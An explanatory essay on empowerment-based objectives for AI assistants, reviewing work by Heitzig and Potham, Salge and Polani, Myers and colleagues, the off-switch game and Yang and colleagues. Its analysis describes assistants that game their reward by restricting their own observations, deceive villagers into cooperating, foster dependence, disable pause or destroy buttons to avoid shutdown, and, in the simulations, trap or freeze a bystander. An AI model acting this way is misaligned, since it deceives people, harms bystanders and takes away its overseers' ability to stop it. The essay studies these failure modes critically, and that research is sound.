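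The coding assistant Empower has a mild form of this problem, because its theory can give a variable's name as much weight as the choice of algorithm. Heitzig and Potham recognize a similar problem in their measure, which counts the goals a person could attain. If designers list some goals in many more variants than others, those goals dominate the total, and someone could manipulate the list. They therefore suggest counting every possible state of the world model as one goal instead. That removes the arbitrary choice of which goals to list, but each of the 10³⁰⁰ texts still counts as a separate goal. The designers could leave the text out of the model, but then the assistant would have no reason to protect her ability to write.

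### The senses and actions in the model

Salge and Polani treat the choice of sensors and actuators (the parts of a body that act, such as legs or a voice) as a hidden parameter of empowerment. An agent that senses only its position will care only about where it can go. One that can see may also care about which views it can reach. So when a robot calculates a person's empowerment, the senses included in its model of her affect which of her abilities it protects. Designers have a reason to include only a few senses, because this makes the calculation much faster.

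A robot that tidies a pianist's flat might model only her position. If she can reach 60 squares of floor and the piano covers another four, removing the piano raises her empowerment from 5.91 bits to 6. Losing her music doesn't affect the score because the model doesn't include sound. Likewise, the robot could disconnect her phone without lowering the score if its list of her actions includes walking but not speaking.

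Salge and Polani suggest that evolution partly solves this problem for animals, because senses that register nothing relevant tend to disappear. No such process adjusts a robot's model of a person, so the robot's designers have to choose which of the person's senses to include.

Salge and Polani let the person and the robot in their simulations each sense only their own position, so that the person's empowerment and her influence over the robot, which they call transfer empowerment, could be given different weights. If she could sense everything the robot senses, her empowerment would already include that influence. They expect a bit of human empowerment to be worth more than a bit of transfer empowerment. Their warning about sensors follows from the definition, and they didn't test it by comparing robots that had different models of the same person.

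Adding senses to the model protects more of a person's abilities but also counts more trivial outcomes. A microphone would give a robot a reason to keep the person's piano, but an equally good reason to keep a box of whistles. To distinguish the piano from the whistles, the designers need to know something about what the person values.

### An assistant that looks away

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might hack its reward. They don't explain how, but the umbrella example from the definition of empowerment suggests one way.

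The ESR method estimates a person's influence from how much her action improves the prediction of later states, given what the assistant already observes. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and she looks at the sky each morning and takes an umbrella exactly when it is going to rain. If the assistant can also see the sky, her umbrella doesn't improve its prediction of whether the streets will get wet, so the estimate of her influence over the streets is 0 bits. If the assistant turns its camera away from the window, her umbrella predicts wet streets perfectly and the estimate rises to 1 bit, even though she still has no effect on whether they get wet. Calculating empowerment from interventions would avoid this error, but ESR learns from recorded behaviour.

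Myers and colleagues warn of this problem but don't demonstrate it experimentally. Their simulations gave the assistant the state of the grid or a picture of the kitchen, so it had no camera to turn away. Designers could calculate the reward from sensors that the assistant can't influence, which is easy in a simulation but harder for a household robot that carries its own cameras.

An assistant's model of the world can also be wrong in ways that inflate its score. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, especially of how people behave, that would lead to "wishful thinking". For example, an assistant that overestimated how reliably people choose might judge that a confusing control panel empowers them. They call for independent researchers to look for such faults in the whole system, including the way it learns its model.

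### Making people predictable

Noise lowers channel capacity, so an assistant can raise a person's empowerment by making her surroundings more predictable. This often helps her. For example, a lift that always goes to the right floor gives her more control than one that sometimes doesn't. The effect of noise also gives Salge and Polani's robot a reason not to interfere with her actions at random.

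Other people are also a source of noise. Suppose a woman can suggest any of four plans for the evening to her friends. They follow her suggestion 70% of the time and otherwise choose one of the other three plans, each equally often. This gives her 0.64 bits of empowerment. A group that considers only two plans, but always does the one she suggests, gives her 1 bit. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would prefer the second group, even though it considers half as many plans.

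An AI maximizing a person's empowerment could make her suggestions to her friends work more reliably by pressing them to agree with her, which would harm them too, or by replacing them with machines. She would gain control in a narrow sense. But she may want friends who make up their own minds, and the measure treats their independence only as noise.

Salge and Polani point out that the assistant's ignorance lowers the score just as real randomness does. A robot might predict accurately what a person can do at home but know little about a foreign city. It would then calculate a lower empowerment for her when she travels there, even if she can do more in that city. Keeping her at home would raise the estimate without improving her abilities.

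The evidence for this comes from two agents that were protecting their own empowerment: the dungeon companion that fled from the player and the robot in Salge and Polani's maps. Neither study tested an assistant that could raise someone's score by changing how other people behaved.

### False beliefs that help people cooperate

Unlike the 2005 measure, Heitzig and Potham's objective depends on what people expect others to do, which can give an assistant a reason to deceive them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of their proposal, gives two conditions for this: the assistant must be able to influence what people believe about one another's behaviour, and correct beliefs must leave them less able to attain their goals.

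In an invented example, ten villagers want to repair a bridge, which takes at least eight of them. Each will come only if she thinks exactly seven others are coming, because then the repair depends on her. The assistant privately tells each of them that seven others have agreed. All ten come and repair the bridge. If each had known that nine others were coming, she would have stayed at home.

The score rises because the villagers can now cross the river, which is a real gain in what they can do, unlike the recorded keystrokes. But they didn't control the decision that led to it, because each acted on a falsehood the assistant had chosen. By the definition Sharma and colleagues use, the villagers are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, even if they are glad to have the bridge.

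In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham hypothesize such manipulation but don't analyze it formally. They leave open whether it would be undesirable, because the assistant would do it only when it increased people's total power. That seems too generous, because the assistant decides what counts as an increase, and people who don't know about the deception can't correct its miscalculations.

They nevertheless suggest fixing this by subtracting a penalty for the difference between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the assistant predicts. The penalty is zero when the two agree, so the assistant would also have a reason to share its predictions. In the example, each villager expects seven others and the assistant expects nine, so the penalty would apply to the deception.

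The penalty prevents a deception only if it is larger than the gain from deceiving, and somebody has to choose its size. It also treats the assistant's predictions as the truth, so if they are wrong, it penalizes correct beliefs. The assistant can apply the penalty only if it knows what people believe. As described, the penalty covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, so an assistant could still mislead the villagers about the state of the bridge or about itself.

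### Dependence on the assistant

An objective that counts only human power can also permit a large shift of power to the assistant. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and tells a person everything it finds. If she can understand only some of the findings, the robot may gain more from the research than she does. Suppose her power rises from 10 bits to 11 and the robot's rises from 10 to 20. Her options have doubled and the robot's have increased about a thousandfold, but the score includes only her one-bit gain.

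The robot in this example gains power as a side effect of helping people. It doesn't seek power as an end in itself, which *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes as a risk with agents that maximize their own empowerment. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether the robot's power is a problem as long as people also gain. The risk is that people keep their new abilities only while the robot continues to help them.

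A person can become dependent without any such research. If an assistant does all her paperwork, she may forget how to do it herself. As long as the assistant keeps working, she can get it done, so her measured power stays high. Her dependence also gives the assistant a stronger reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant should plan as if it might stop working. Its model of the future would include a fixed chance, at every step, that it breaks down and does nothing from then on, or for a while. To see the effect, compare two ways of helping someone:

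| Way of helping | Her power while the assistant works | Her power after it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does everything for her | 8 bits | 3 bits |
| Teaches her to do it | 7 bits | 6 bits |

If the assistant never expects to fail, it does everything for her. If its discount factor is 0.99 and it assumes a 1% chance of failing permanently at each step, about half of the total weight falls on the time after it has failed. The weighted average is then about 5.5 bits for doing everything and 6.5 for teaching, so it teaches her. Heitzig and Potham recommend an assumed failure rate above one minus the discount factor, which here means above 1%. With a much lower rate, the assistant would give little weight to what happens after it fails.

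They also describe a more pessimistic version, in which the assistant assumes that it may become corrupted and start to minimize people's power. Because any power it gathered could later be used to harm people, the assistant would have a reason to limit its own power even while it was working properly. This would address the case of the robot with 20 bits.

These are short proposals in an appendix, with no experiments. A real assistant may fail far less often than once in 100 steps, so planning for that rate means giving people less help than they could safely have. Some people also have good reasons to depend on a machine. A man who can't walk may prefer a robot that carries him every day to one that keeps trying to teach him to manage without it. The calculation also works only if the assistant can predict how fast a person's skills will fade.

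### Choosing good actions often, but not always

Penalties and assumed failures deal with problems that somebody has foreseen. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and they worry that an assistant that always took the highest-scoring action would push those aspects to extremes. They therefore use soft maximization, which favours actions with higher scores without always taking the highest:

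probability of an action ∝ 2^(βQ)

Here Q is the action's score in bits, based on expected long-term human power, and β sets how strongly the assistant favours high scores. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action. If two actions' scores are one bit apart, it chooses the higher-scoring one twice as often as the other at β = 1 and 32 times as often at β = 5.

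| Difference in Q | Odds of the better action at β = 1 | Odds at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 1.07 to 1 | 1.41 to 1 |
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 3 bits | 8 to 1 | 32,768 to 1 |

Because the score is logarithmic, a delay that affects all options equally lowers every Q by the same amount and leaves the odds of choosing each one unchanged. The assistant therefore prefers its other options to a distant loss of human power as strongly as it would if the loss were immediate. Some randomness in its choices also lets it try actions it knows little about, which can improve its model.

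The rule helps when the scores are slightly wrong. If two actions' scores differ by a tenth of a bit, the difference may well be an error, and the assistant is almost equally likely to choose either action. The rule does little to offset large errors. If the recorder scored 997 bits and a chance to change careers scored 10, the odds in favour of the recorder would be 2⁹⁸⁷ to 1 even at β = 1.

A low β also makes the assistant less dependable when the scores are right. At β = 1, it chooses the worse of two actions one bit apart a third of the time. With 100 worse actions, each one bit below the best, it takes the best action only 2% of the time at β = 1 and 24% at β = 5. Even with only two actions one bit apart, where β = 5 gives odds of 32 to 1 for the better one, an assistant that faces the choice 100 times has about a 95% chance of taking the worse action at least once. Heitzig and Potham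 say that β must balance the risk of taking actions that lower people's power according to the measure against the risk of taking actions that only seem to raise it, but they give no formula for finding that balance.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested a robot with this rule on a small grid. A locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. They gradually raised β from 1 to 5 during training, and in all five runs the robot learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and step aside so she could pass.

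This experiment shows that a robot can learn several helpful steps in a row without always taking the highest-scoring action. It doesn't test whether soft maximization prevents reward hacking, because every outcome that counted was a place the person might want to go, and nobody else was on the grid for her to have false beliefs about. Heitzig and Potham say the approach still needs testing in large, safety-critical settings with real people.

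### Empowerment as a limit

An assistant could also have another task and treat human power only as a constraint. Heitzig and Potham suggest it could try to learn and serve the wishes of the person it works for, as in an assistance game, but only through actions that don't reduce people's power in the long run. In one version, it may take an action only if the expected long-term score afterwards is at least as high as it would be if people's total power stayed at its present level forever.

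The limit would remove much of the motive for reward hacking. Once an action meets it, the assistant gains nothing from raising the score further, so it has no reason to install the recorder just for the extra bits. The limit would also let people use up some of their options, as long as total power didn't fall below the required level.

The assistant would have to infer goals again, although mistakes might do less damage within the limit. It could also offset real losses with worthless gains. If its task would take away someone's choice of career, recording two more keystrokes would bring the total back above the limit.

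Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that requiring power never to fall could make the problem impossible to solve, because sometimes no action would meet the requirement. If a flood is about to destroy a village's only bridge, people will lose power whatever the assistant does, so a strict rule would forbid every action, including the ones that would help them most.

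## Measuring power by the goals a person can attain

An assistant needs a way to measure human power, whether that power is its objective or only a limit on what it may do. The 2005 definition, channel capacity, counts the outcomes a person's actions could produce, even if she would never find the right actions. Heitzig and Potham instead measure how likely she would be to get each thing she might want, given how she actually behaves. An assistant that uses their measure has reasons to keep menus short, ask for confirmation and announce its plans, none of which follow from channel capacity, but it also has a reason to stop people from destroying it.

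### From goals to bits

In this approach, a goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which a woman is on the third floor. For each goal she might have, the assistant calculates her goal-attainment capability, C. This is 1 if she has already attained the goal, and 0 if everything is over and she hasn't. In any other state s,

C(s) = γ × expected value of C(s′)

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. C is therefore the probability that she reaches the goal, reduced for delay. If she would reach the third floor with 90% probability, and it would take ten steps, her capability with γ = 0.99 is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.81.

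The expected value depends on what she would do if she had that goal, what other people are likely to do, and what the assistant itself will do. If she can reach a goal only with help that the assistant would refuse to give, that goal counts as unattainable.

Her individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all her possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If delay doesn't matter, someone who is certain to attain whichever of k goals she chooses has log₂ k bits of power. With ζ = 2, someone with capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 for three goals has log₂(1 + 0.64 + 0.25), or 0.92 bits.

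Unlike under effective empowerment, a working lift has value under this measure even for the woman who always goes to the third floor. The assistant works out what she would do for each of the four floors she might want, so the lift gives her 2 bits whichever floor she uses. The measure also distinguishes people who know that a switch is reversed from those who don't. Someone who doesn't know presses the wrong side whatever she wants, so her capability for both outcomes is 0.

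The assistant doesn't need to know which goal she has, but it needs a model of how she would act if she had each one. Goal inference needs the same kind of model, and a wrong model harms both methods. The assistant also can't check most of its predictions by watching her, because she never pursues most of the goals on the list. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the possible goals from language models trained on data about people in general, so that nobody has to collect data on what a particular person might want.

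They also describe an intermediate approach, in which the assistant starts with no view of her goals, gradually learns which are more likely, and gives those more weight in the sum. The faster it learned, the more it would behave like an ordinary assistant that serves her actual goal.

### Why the formula has this form

Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formula from axioms, properties they think any such measure should have. For C, they require among other things that it depend only on how likely each course of events is, that it be 0 only for goals she can't reach, and that its value now depend only on its possible values one step later. Many formulas meet these conditions. For example, the conditions don't settle whether a person certain to have a capability of 0.5 is better off than one with an even chance of 0 or 1. The formula above treats the two alike, which Heitzig and Potham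 call a pragmatic choice of the simplest form.

The axioms for I are stricter:

| Requirement | What it does to the formula |
|---|---|
| It doesn't matter which goals have which capabilities, each goal contributes independently, and goals she can't reach add nothing | I depends on a sum of one term per goal |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | Each term grows faster than C |
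| Reducing all capabilities by the same factor never changes which situation is better | Each term is a power of C, so with the previous row ζ > 1 |
| Power over two unrelated parts of life adds up | I is the logarithm of the sum |

For example, if a woman can choose any of four floors and any of eight films, she has 4 × 8 = 32 combined goals. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so her 2 bits for floors and 3 bits for films add up to 5 bits.

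The second row is the most debatable. One student might have a 50% chance of succeeding as a doctor and the same chance as a musician, while another has a 90% chance as a doctor and a 10% chance as a musician. Each student's capabilities sum to 1 with ζ = 1, but with ζ = 2 the sums are 0.5 and 0.82, so the second student has more power. That seems right if reliability matters most, but the second student is worse off if she wants to be a musician. In the extreme case, a person with one certain outcome and no choice has more power by this measure than a person with an even chance at either of two outcomes.

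Heitzig and Potham use symmetry to justify setting ζ to exactly 2. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits. If chance alone decides, with every outcome equally likely, she has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits. With ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, so full control and no control are equally far from zero. This symmetry gives designers little reason to think that 2 produces the best behaviour. The argument also requires that her starting state satisfy no goal, whereas the full proposal requires every state to satisfy at least one, which keeps I from falling below zero. The examples below leave the starting state out, so some of their values are negative.

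The first row means that all goals count equally, so the measure inherits the objections to counting options.

### How it compares with channel capacity

If each action has only one possible result and the person never makes mistakes, I equals channel capacity. When results are uncertain, the value of I can exceed channel capacity. It is never lower if ζ = 1, the person always chooses the best action, and each final state counts as a separate goal.

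The proof measures the distance between distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, introduced earlier. Let Z be the sum, over all outcomes, of the highest probability that any action gives each outcome. In this setting, I equals log₂ Z. Dividing each of these highest probabilities by Z gives a distribution over outcomes, Q. No action makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as Q does, so no action's outcome distribution is farther than log₂ Z from Q. Mutual information is the average distance of these outcome distributions from their own average, and measuring from Q instead can't make that distance smaller. Mutual information therefore can't exceed log₂ Z, however the person chooses her actions.

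The two actions whose outcomes swap 10% of the time have a channel capacity of 0.53 bits. She can attain either outcome with 90% probability, so I is log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits when ζ = 1 and 0.70 bits when ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for ζ above 1, I is at least as high as a version of channel capacity that subtracts a penalty for unpredictable results.

The inequality can fail once the person makes mistakes, because mistakes lower I but leave channel capacity unchanged.

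### Menus that are too long

Suppose the assistant can offer a person any number of options, k, each leading to a different outcome. She is Boltzmann-rational, with a reliability of β, and the option she wants is worth 1 to her while the others are worth 0. She picks the right one with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Every extra option adds a goal but also another way to slip. Putting this probability into the formula for I and finding the maximum gives

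k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 options:

| Options | Chance she gets what she wants | Individual power I | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 bits | 5.64 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

An assistant that maximized channel capacity would keep adding options. An assistant that used I with ζ = 1 would do the same, because the sum of the person's capabilities would keep rising slowly towards e^β. Only the preference for reliability limits the number of options.

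With 19 options, though, she gets something she didn't want almost half the time. For other values of β too, her chance of success at the best menu size is roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ, which is one half for ζ = 2. Few people would call that menu ideal. With ζ = 7, the best menu has three options and she succeeds 91% of the time, but the symmetry argument for ζ = 2 no longer applies.

The answer is also very sensitive to β. If β is 5 instead of 3, the best menu has about 147 options. And the model assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting, however the list is arranged, but people can find one name among a thousand if the list is alphabetical.

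The measure does give the assistant a reason to help people choose well. If the woman is tired and a rest would raise her β from 3 to 4, it would also raise her power with the same 19 options from 2.40 to 3.43 bits. No change to the menu could raise her power as much while she is tired. Channel capacity, by contrast, is 4.25 bits whether she rests or not.

### Asking before acting

People sometimes give the wrong order by mistake. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants the assistant to do task A or task B, and she says the wrong thing 10% of the time. The assistant decides in advance how many times she must confirm an order before it obeys. If her answers conflict, they start again. With k as the total number of matching answers required and ε as her error rate, her capability for either task is

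C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

The numerator is the chance that she answers correctly every time in one round, discounted for delay. The denominator accounts for the rounds that end in a conflict and have to be repeated. With γ = 0.99, the results are:

| Answers required | Chance of the wrong task | Average steps taken | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
| Order and one confirmation | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
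| Order and two confirmations | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

The assistant asks for confirmation only once, which prevents most mistakes. Asking a second time would prevent nearly all the rest, but the delay would outweigh the benefit.

The assistant doesn't always ask for more confirmations when a person makes more mistakes. If the person's error rate is 1%, it obeys immediately. At 30% it asks for two confirmations, but at 48% it asks for only one, because someone who errs that often will also keep rejecting correct orders when asked to confirm them.

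These numbers depend on small modelling choices. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham used the same error rate and discount and found that the assistant would ask twice. That version didn't count the delay from the first round of questions.

The example also assumes that the assistant cares only about her present power. If it cares about her later power too, it asks more often, because an irreversible task ends her ability to choose. The assistant that kept a woman waiting at the junction of eight paths had the same motive. Here, the assistant can still gain by delaying her, but not by delaying her forever, because goals it would never let her reach add nothing to her power. If it always asked her to wait, the eight paths would give her no more power than she would have if she could only stand in one place.

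### Announcing a plan in advance

Suppose an assistant can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the assistant promises to do A when she presses the first button and B when she presses the second, she can get whichever she wants, and her power is 1 bit. If it does A without waiting for her, she can attain only one goal, so her power is 0.

The third possibility is that it plans to respond to the buttons in the same way but doesn't tell her. She has to press one at random, so she gets what she wants half the time. With ζ = 2 her power is log₂(0.25 + 0.25), or −1 bit, which is worse than having no choice. Channel capacity is 1 bit with or without the labels, because each button reliably leads to a different task.

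Labels can also help when two agents have to coordinate. If a robot and a person approach each other in a narrow street, they can pass on either side as long as the person knows which one the robot will take. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to announce a side, and to choose the right if the person is used to keeping right.

When there are more goals than buttons, the assistant has to group the goals. One proposed method is to start with one random goal for each button and find the behaviour that serves that goal best. The assistant then assigns every other goal to the button that serves it best, works out a new behaviour for each group, and repeats.

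The 2026 version includes a general theorem about commitments. It assumes a single, perfectly rational person and an assistant that can bind itself to any plan. If the assistant promises to do what it would have done anyway, the person can still act as she would have without the promise, but she now knows what the assistant will do and may find a better way to act. The promise therefore can't reduce her power and usually increases it.

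The theorem also states that no other promise would be better, which seems to be wrong. The two buttons are a counterexample. If she doesn't know what they do, the assistant's best option without a promise is to carry out A whichever button she presses. Promising to do that leaves her with 0 bits, while promising to follow the labels gives her 1 bit. The proof shows that a promise is at least as good as the same behaviour without one, but it doesn't show which promise is best.

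In the 2025 version, the assistant also assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption because it rewards promises, not because it is realistic. This may make other conclusions drawn from the same model of people less accurate.

### A pause button but no destroy button

The assistant also influences whether people can stop it. Heitzig and Potham imagine an assistant with one button that pauses or resumes it and another that destroys it permanently. The assistant can enable or disable either button while it is running. It assumes that, if the buttons work, the person will keep it paused for a fixed share of the time, p, and destroy it with a fixed probability, q, at each step.

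Suppose a person can attain 100 goals while the assistant is running and 90 without it. A working pause button adds one goal in both cases, because she might want the assistant paused. At each step the assistant receives a penalty of 1 divided by the number of goals she can attain, so losing a goal matters more when she can attain few. With the button disabled, the penalty is always 1/100. With it enabled, the penalty is 1/101 while the assistant runs and 1/91 while it is paused. If γ = 0.99, enabling the button is better as long as she pauses the assistant less than about 9% of the time.

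The destroy button also adds an option, but using it permanently leaves her with 90 goals. The assistant enables it only if her chance of pressing it is below about 1 in 1,200 per step, or about 8% over 100 steps. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most parameter values, the assistant permits pausing and prevents destruction.

The first half of this conclusion depends on how useful the assistant is. It also depends on how the buttons count. The 2026 version describes the numbers of goals as bits, but its algebra treats them as counts, as the 2025 version did. By the axiom that power over separate matters adds up, a pause button should double the number of goals, since she can combine each one with the assistant running or paused. The two readings give very different limits on how often she can pause it before it disables the button:

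| Goals she can attain without the assistant, out of 100 with it | Limit if the button adds one goal | Limit if the button doubles the goals |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9.2% of the time | None |
| 50 | 1.0% | None |
| 10 | 0.12% | 11% |

Under the published algebra, an assistant that someone relies on for most of what she can do would allow almost no pausing. Under the doubled version, the assistant would allow much more, but it would still disable the destroy button unless she is unlikely to press it.

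In 2025, Heitzig and Potham gave a more reassuring figure. They reported that if p and q were both 1%, the assistant would disable both buttons only when the person could attain about one goal without it. With the formulas in the 2026 version, the threshold is about 49 goals.

These results are all proofs about toy situations with one person and a few states, in which the assistant knows exactly how often people make mistakes or press buttons. The proofs about promises and buttons also assume that the assistant always takes the best action, although the proposal uses soft maximization. The only experiment in either version, the key-and-door grid from 2025, had no menus, confirmations or buttons. Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper that will estimate the measure in larger settings and test it.

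### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a better-known argument for why a machine might let people stop it. In the paper, a robot's objective is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and let her stop it.

Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows whether the plan is good, she will stop it only when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch working because it can learn from her decision whether the plan is good.

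The robot has less reason to wait if she makes mistakes. If she is wrong half the time, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot does better to disable the switch. With these numbers, disabling it becomes the better choice once her error rate passes about 43%. A robot that is certain its plan is good has no reason to wait for anyone who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

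When the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

where π′ is how quickly she becomes more willing to let the plan go ahead as it gets better for her. The first term is the benefit of her judgement. The second is what her interventions would cost if they were random. *A later analysis*, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, on the grounds that bell curves and Boltzmann-style errors are usually unrealistic.

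In Heitzig and Potham's example, the person presses the buttons at fixed rates whether or not the assistant is doing harm, so a press carries no information about whether something is wrong. Nothing in the example corresponds to the first term. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that their robot would never gain by waiting for such a person. Heitzig and Potham's assistant permits pausing for a different reason. Being able to pause it is one of the things the person might want.

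In the off-switch game, the robot becomes less willing to be stopped as it becomes more certain of what people want. An assistant that ignores people's actual goals doesn't have this problem, but it becomes less willing to be stopped as it becomes more useful, and its designers are trying to make it more useful.

### Are people in charge?

Arguably they are. A person who can pause an assistant can stop it and take time to decide what to do next. In the model, a paused assistant can't disable anything, so she could also leave it paused for good. But she can't destroy it on impulse or by accident. Many safety systems work this way, and a person who depends on a machine to move or speak might want that protection. The assistant's promises and requests for confirmation give her more control over what it does while it is running.

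The objection is that the assistant decides which buttons work, based on its own estimates of how much it helps her and how often she would stop it. She cannot correct either estimate if it is wrong. An assistant that overrates its usefulness would be more likely to disable the pause button. It would also disable the button if it expected her to leave it paused for good.

In an example from 2025, the assistant can give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases what she can bring about. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if she can otherwise attain 100 goals and γ is 0.99, the assistant would provide the pill only if her chance of taking it at any step were below about one in a million. Many people would approve of that decision, but as with the destroy button, the assistant gives her the option only if she is very unlikely to use it.

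This could fail when the pause button matters most. People are likely to stop an assistant more often when they have lost trust in it, perhaps for good reason. An assistant that treats their presses as a fixed habit would register only a rise in p, and a high enough p gives it a reason to disable the button. Heitzig and Potham's model of human behaviour could in principle include people who press the button because the assistant is doing harm, but the assistant's measure of power would still have to register that harm as a loss of their power. Otherwise, the assistant would count only the help they lost by pausing it.

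## Several people with one assistant

Menus, confirmations and pause buttons involve one person and one assistant. But a robot in a home or a hospital also affects people other than the one it is helping. Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who does research on assistive robots, has said that patients won't use a device regularly unless it also makes their caregiver's life a lot easier. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025; also titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*) cites him to explain why researchers should test assistants with more than one person present.

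In the simulations, the assistant works for one person, the user, while another person, the bystander, pursues his own goal. Each person gets a reward for reaching a goal square, which in some layouts requires picking up a key first. The rewards are independent and both people can stand on the same goal square, so neither has to lose for the other to succeed. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal, and its reward depends only on what the user can do.

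### A box in the hallway

In one layout, the assistant can push and pull boxes next to it, but the two people can't move boxes or walk through them. After training, the assistant acts like this:

1. The user starts trapped in a corner, with the assistant in her way. There is a box to the assistant's right, near the end of a narrow hallway that the bystander has to leave.
2. The assistant pushes the box to the right, which lets the user out of the corner.
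3. The box now blocks the hallway, and the bystander can't get out.
4. The assistant could pull the box back, but it leaves it there.

Yang and colleagues point out that the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box. Suppose either move gives her 2 bits of empowerment, and the bystander has 2 bits if the hallway is open and none if it is blocked. The assistant scores 2 either way, so it has no reason to leave the hallway open. It may even have a slight reason to keep him in the hallway, because he might otherwise block the user's path.

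### How often the bystander loses

Yang and colleagues first trained the simulated people alongside an assistant that moved at random. They then kept the people's behaviour fixed while the assistant learned to empower the user. A bystander counts as disempowered if he ends up with less empowerment than he has alongside a random assistant. They tried four kinds of assistant, each in its own example layout:

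| What the assistant can do | What happened to the bystander |
|---|---|
| Push and pull boxes next to it | It blocked his hallway |
| Only push boxes next to it | It helped the user less, but harmed him about as much |
| Move any box, without having a body | He lost empowerment |
| Move any box, and freeze him for four steps | It learned to freeze him, and did so more often as training went on |

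The last assistant's reward had no term for the bystander. The user had more empowerment the more the assistant froze him, probably because a person who can't move is less likely to block her path.

The results were similar with four different objectives: empowerment, the variance proxy, the number of states the user can reach, and the entropy of those states. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four are calculated from simulations in which the user moves at random. The empowerment estimate is a lower bound on channel capacity. Yang and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on effective empowerment, but that isn't right, because effective empowerment is zero for a user who always makes the same move. These experiments are therefore better evidence about assistants that maximize capacity than about ESR.

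To see whether the harm depended on people's goals, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the hallway layout with the key and goals in different places. In 106 of them (96%), the user's empowerment rose during training and the bystander's fell. In all four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from pushing the box in. But all 110 versions have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so the 96% is weak evidence of how often this would happen in other buildings.

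A revised version of the study adds 400 computer-generated layouts, with rates of disempowerment between 27% and 96%. Every layout starts the user in a spot where boxes can trap her and keeps the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so the user starts with a lot to gain and the bystander with a lot to lose. Yang and colleagues say that the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one person can pass through at a time, though the user doesn't have to start out trapped. Homes and hospitals have many narrow passages, but nobody has measured how often a real assistant would block one.

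An assistant that knew the user's goal and pursued only that goal could neglect bystanders just as one that maximizes empowerment can, for example by leaving a box in someone's way. But the experiments show that leaving goals out of the reward doesn't prevent this neglect, even when people's goals are compatible and the user gains nothing from the harm.

### Adding the bystander's score

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues expected this to solve only part of the problem, but it worked better than that. In the 106 layouts where the first assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased his empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. An appendix reverses the split, reporting an increase in 51 layouts and no significant difference in 55. The changes were small. His empowerment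 averaged about 2% above its level with a random assistant in the layouts where it increased, and 0.6% below that level in the others.

Across the 106 layouts, this made the user's reward significantly lower than with an assistant that served only her, and the bystander's significantly higher. In the original hallway layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

Her loss is puzzling if the assistant could have helped her just as much by stepping aside. In the example above, stepping aside gives a total of 4 bits and pushing the box gives 2, so an assistant that maximized the sum should have stepped aside, leaving her no worse off. Perhaps people's interests conflict in many of the layouts because any place for a box is bad for somebody. Or the assistant may have learned the combined objective less well. The published averages don't distinguish between these explanations.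 A better training method could fix poor learning, but a conflict between people requires a decision about whose interests come first.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that gives up some of the user's reward to protect a bystander may better reflect the values of society as a whole. They leave open whether an assistant should do this, since that depends on whom it is supposed to serve. They also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

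### Giving the least powerful the most weight

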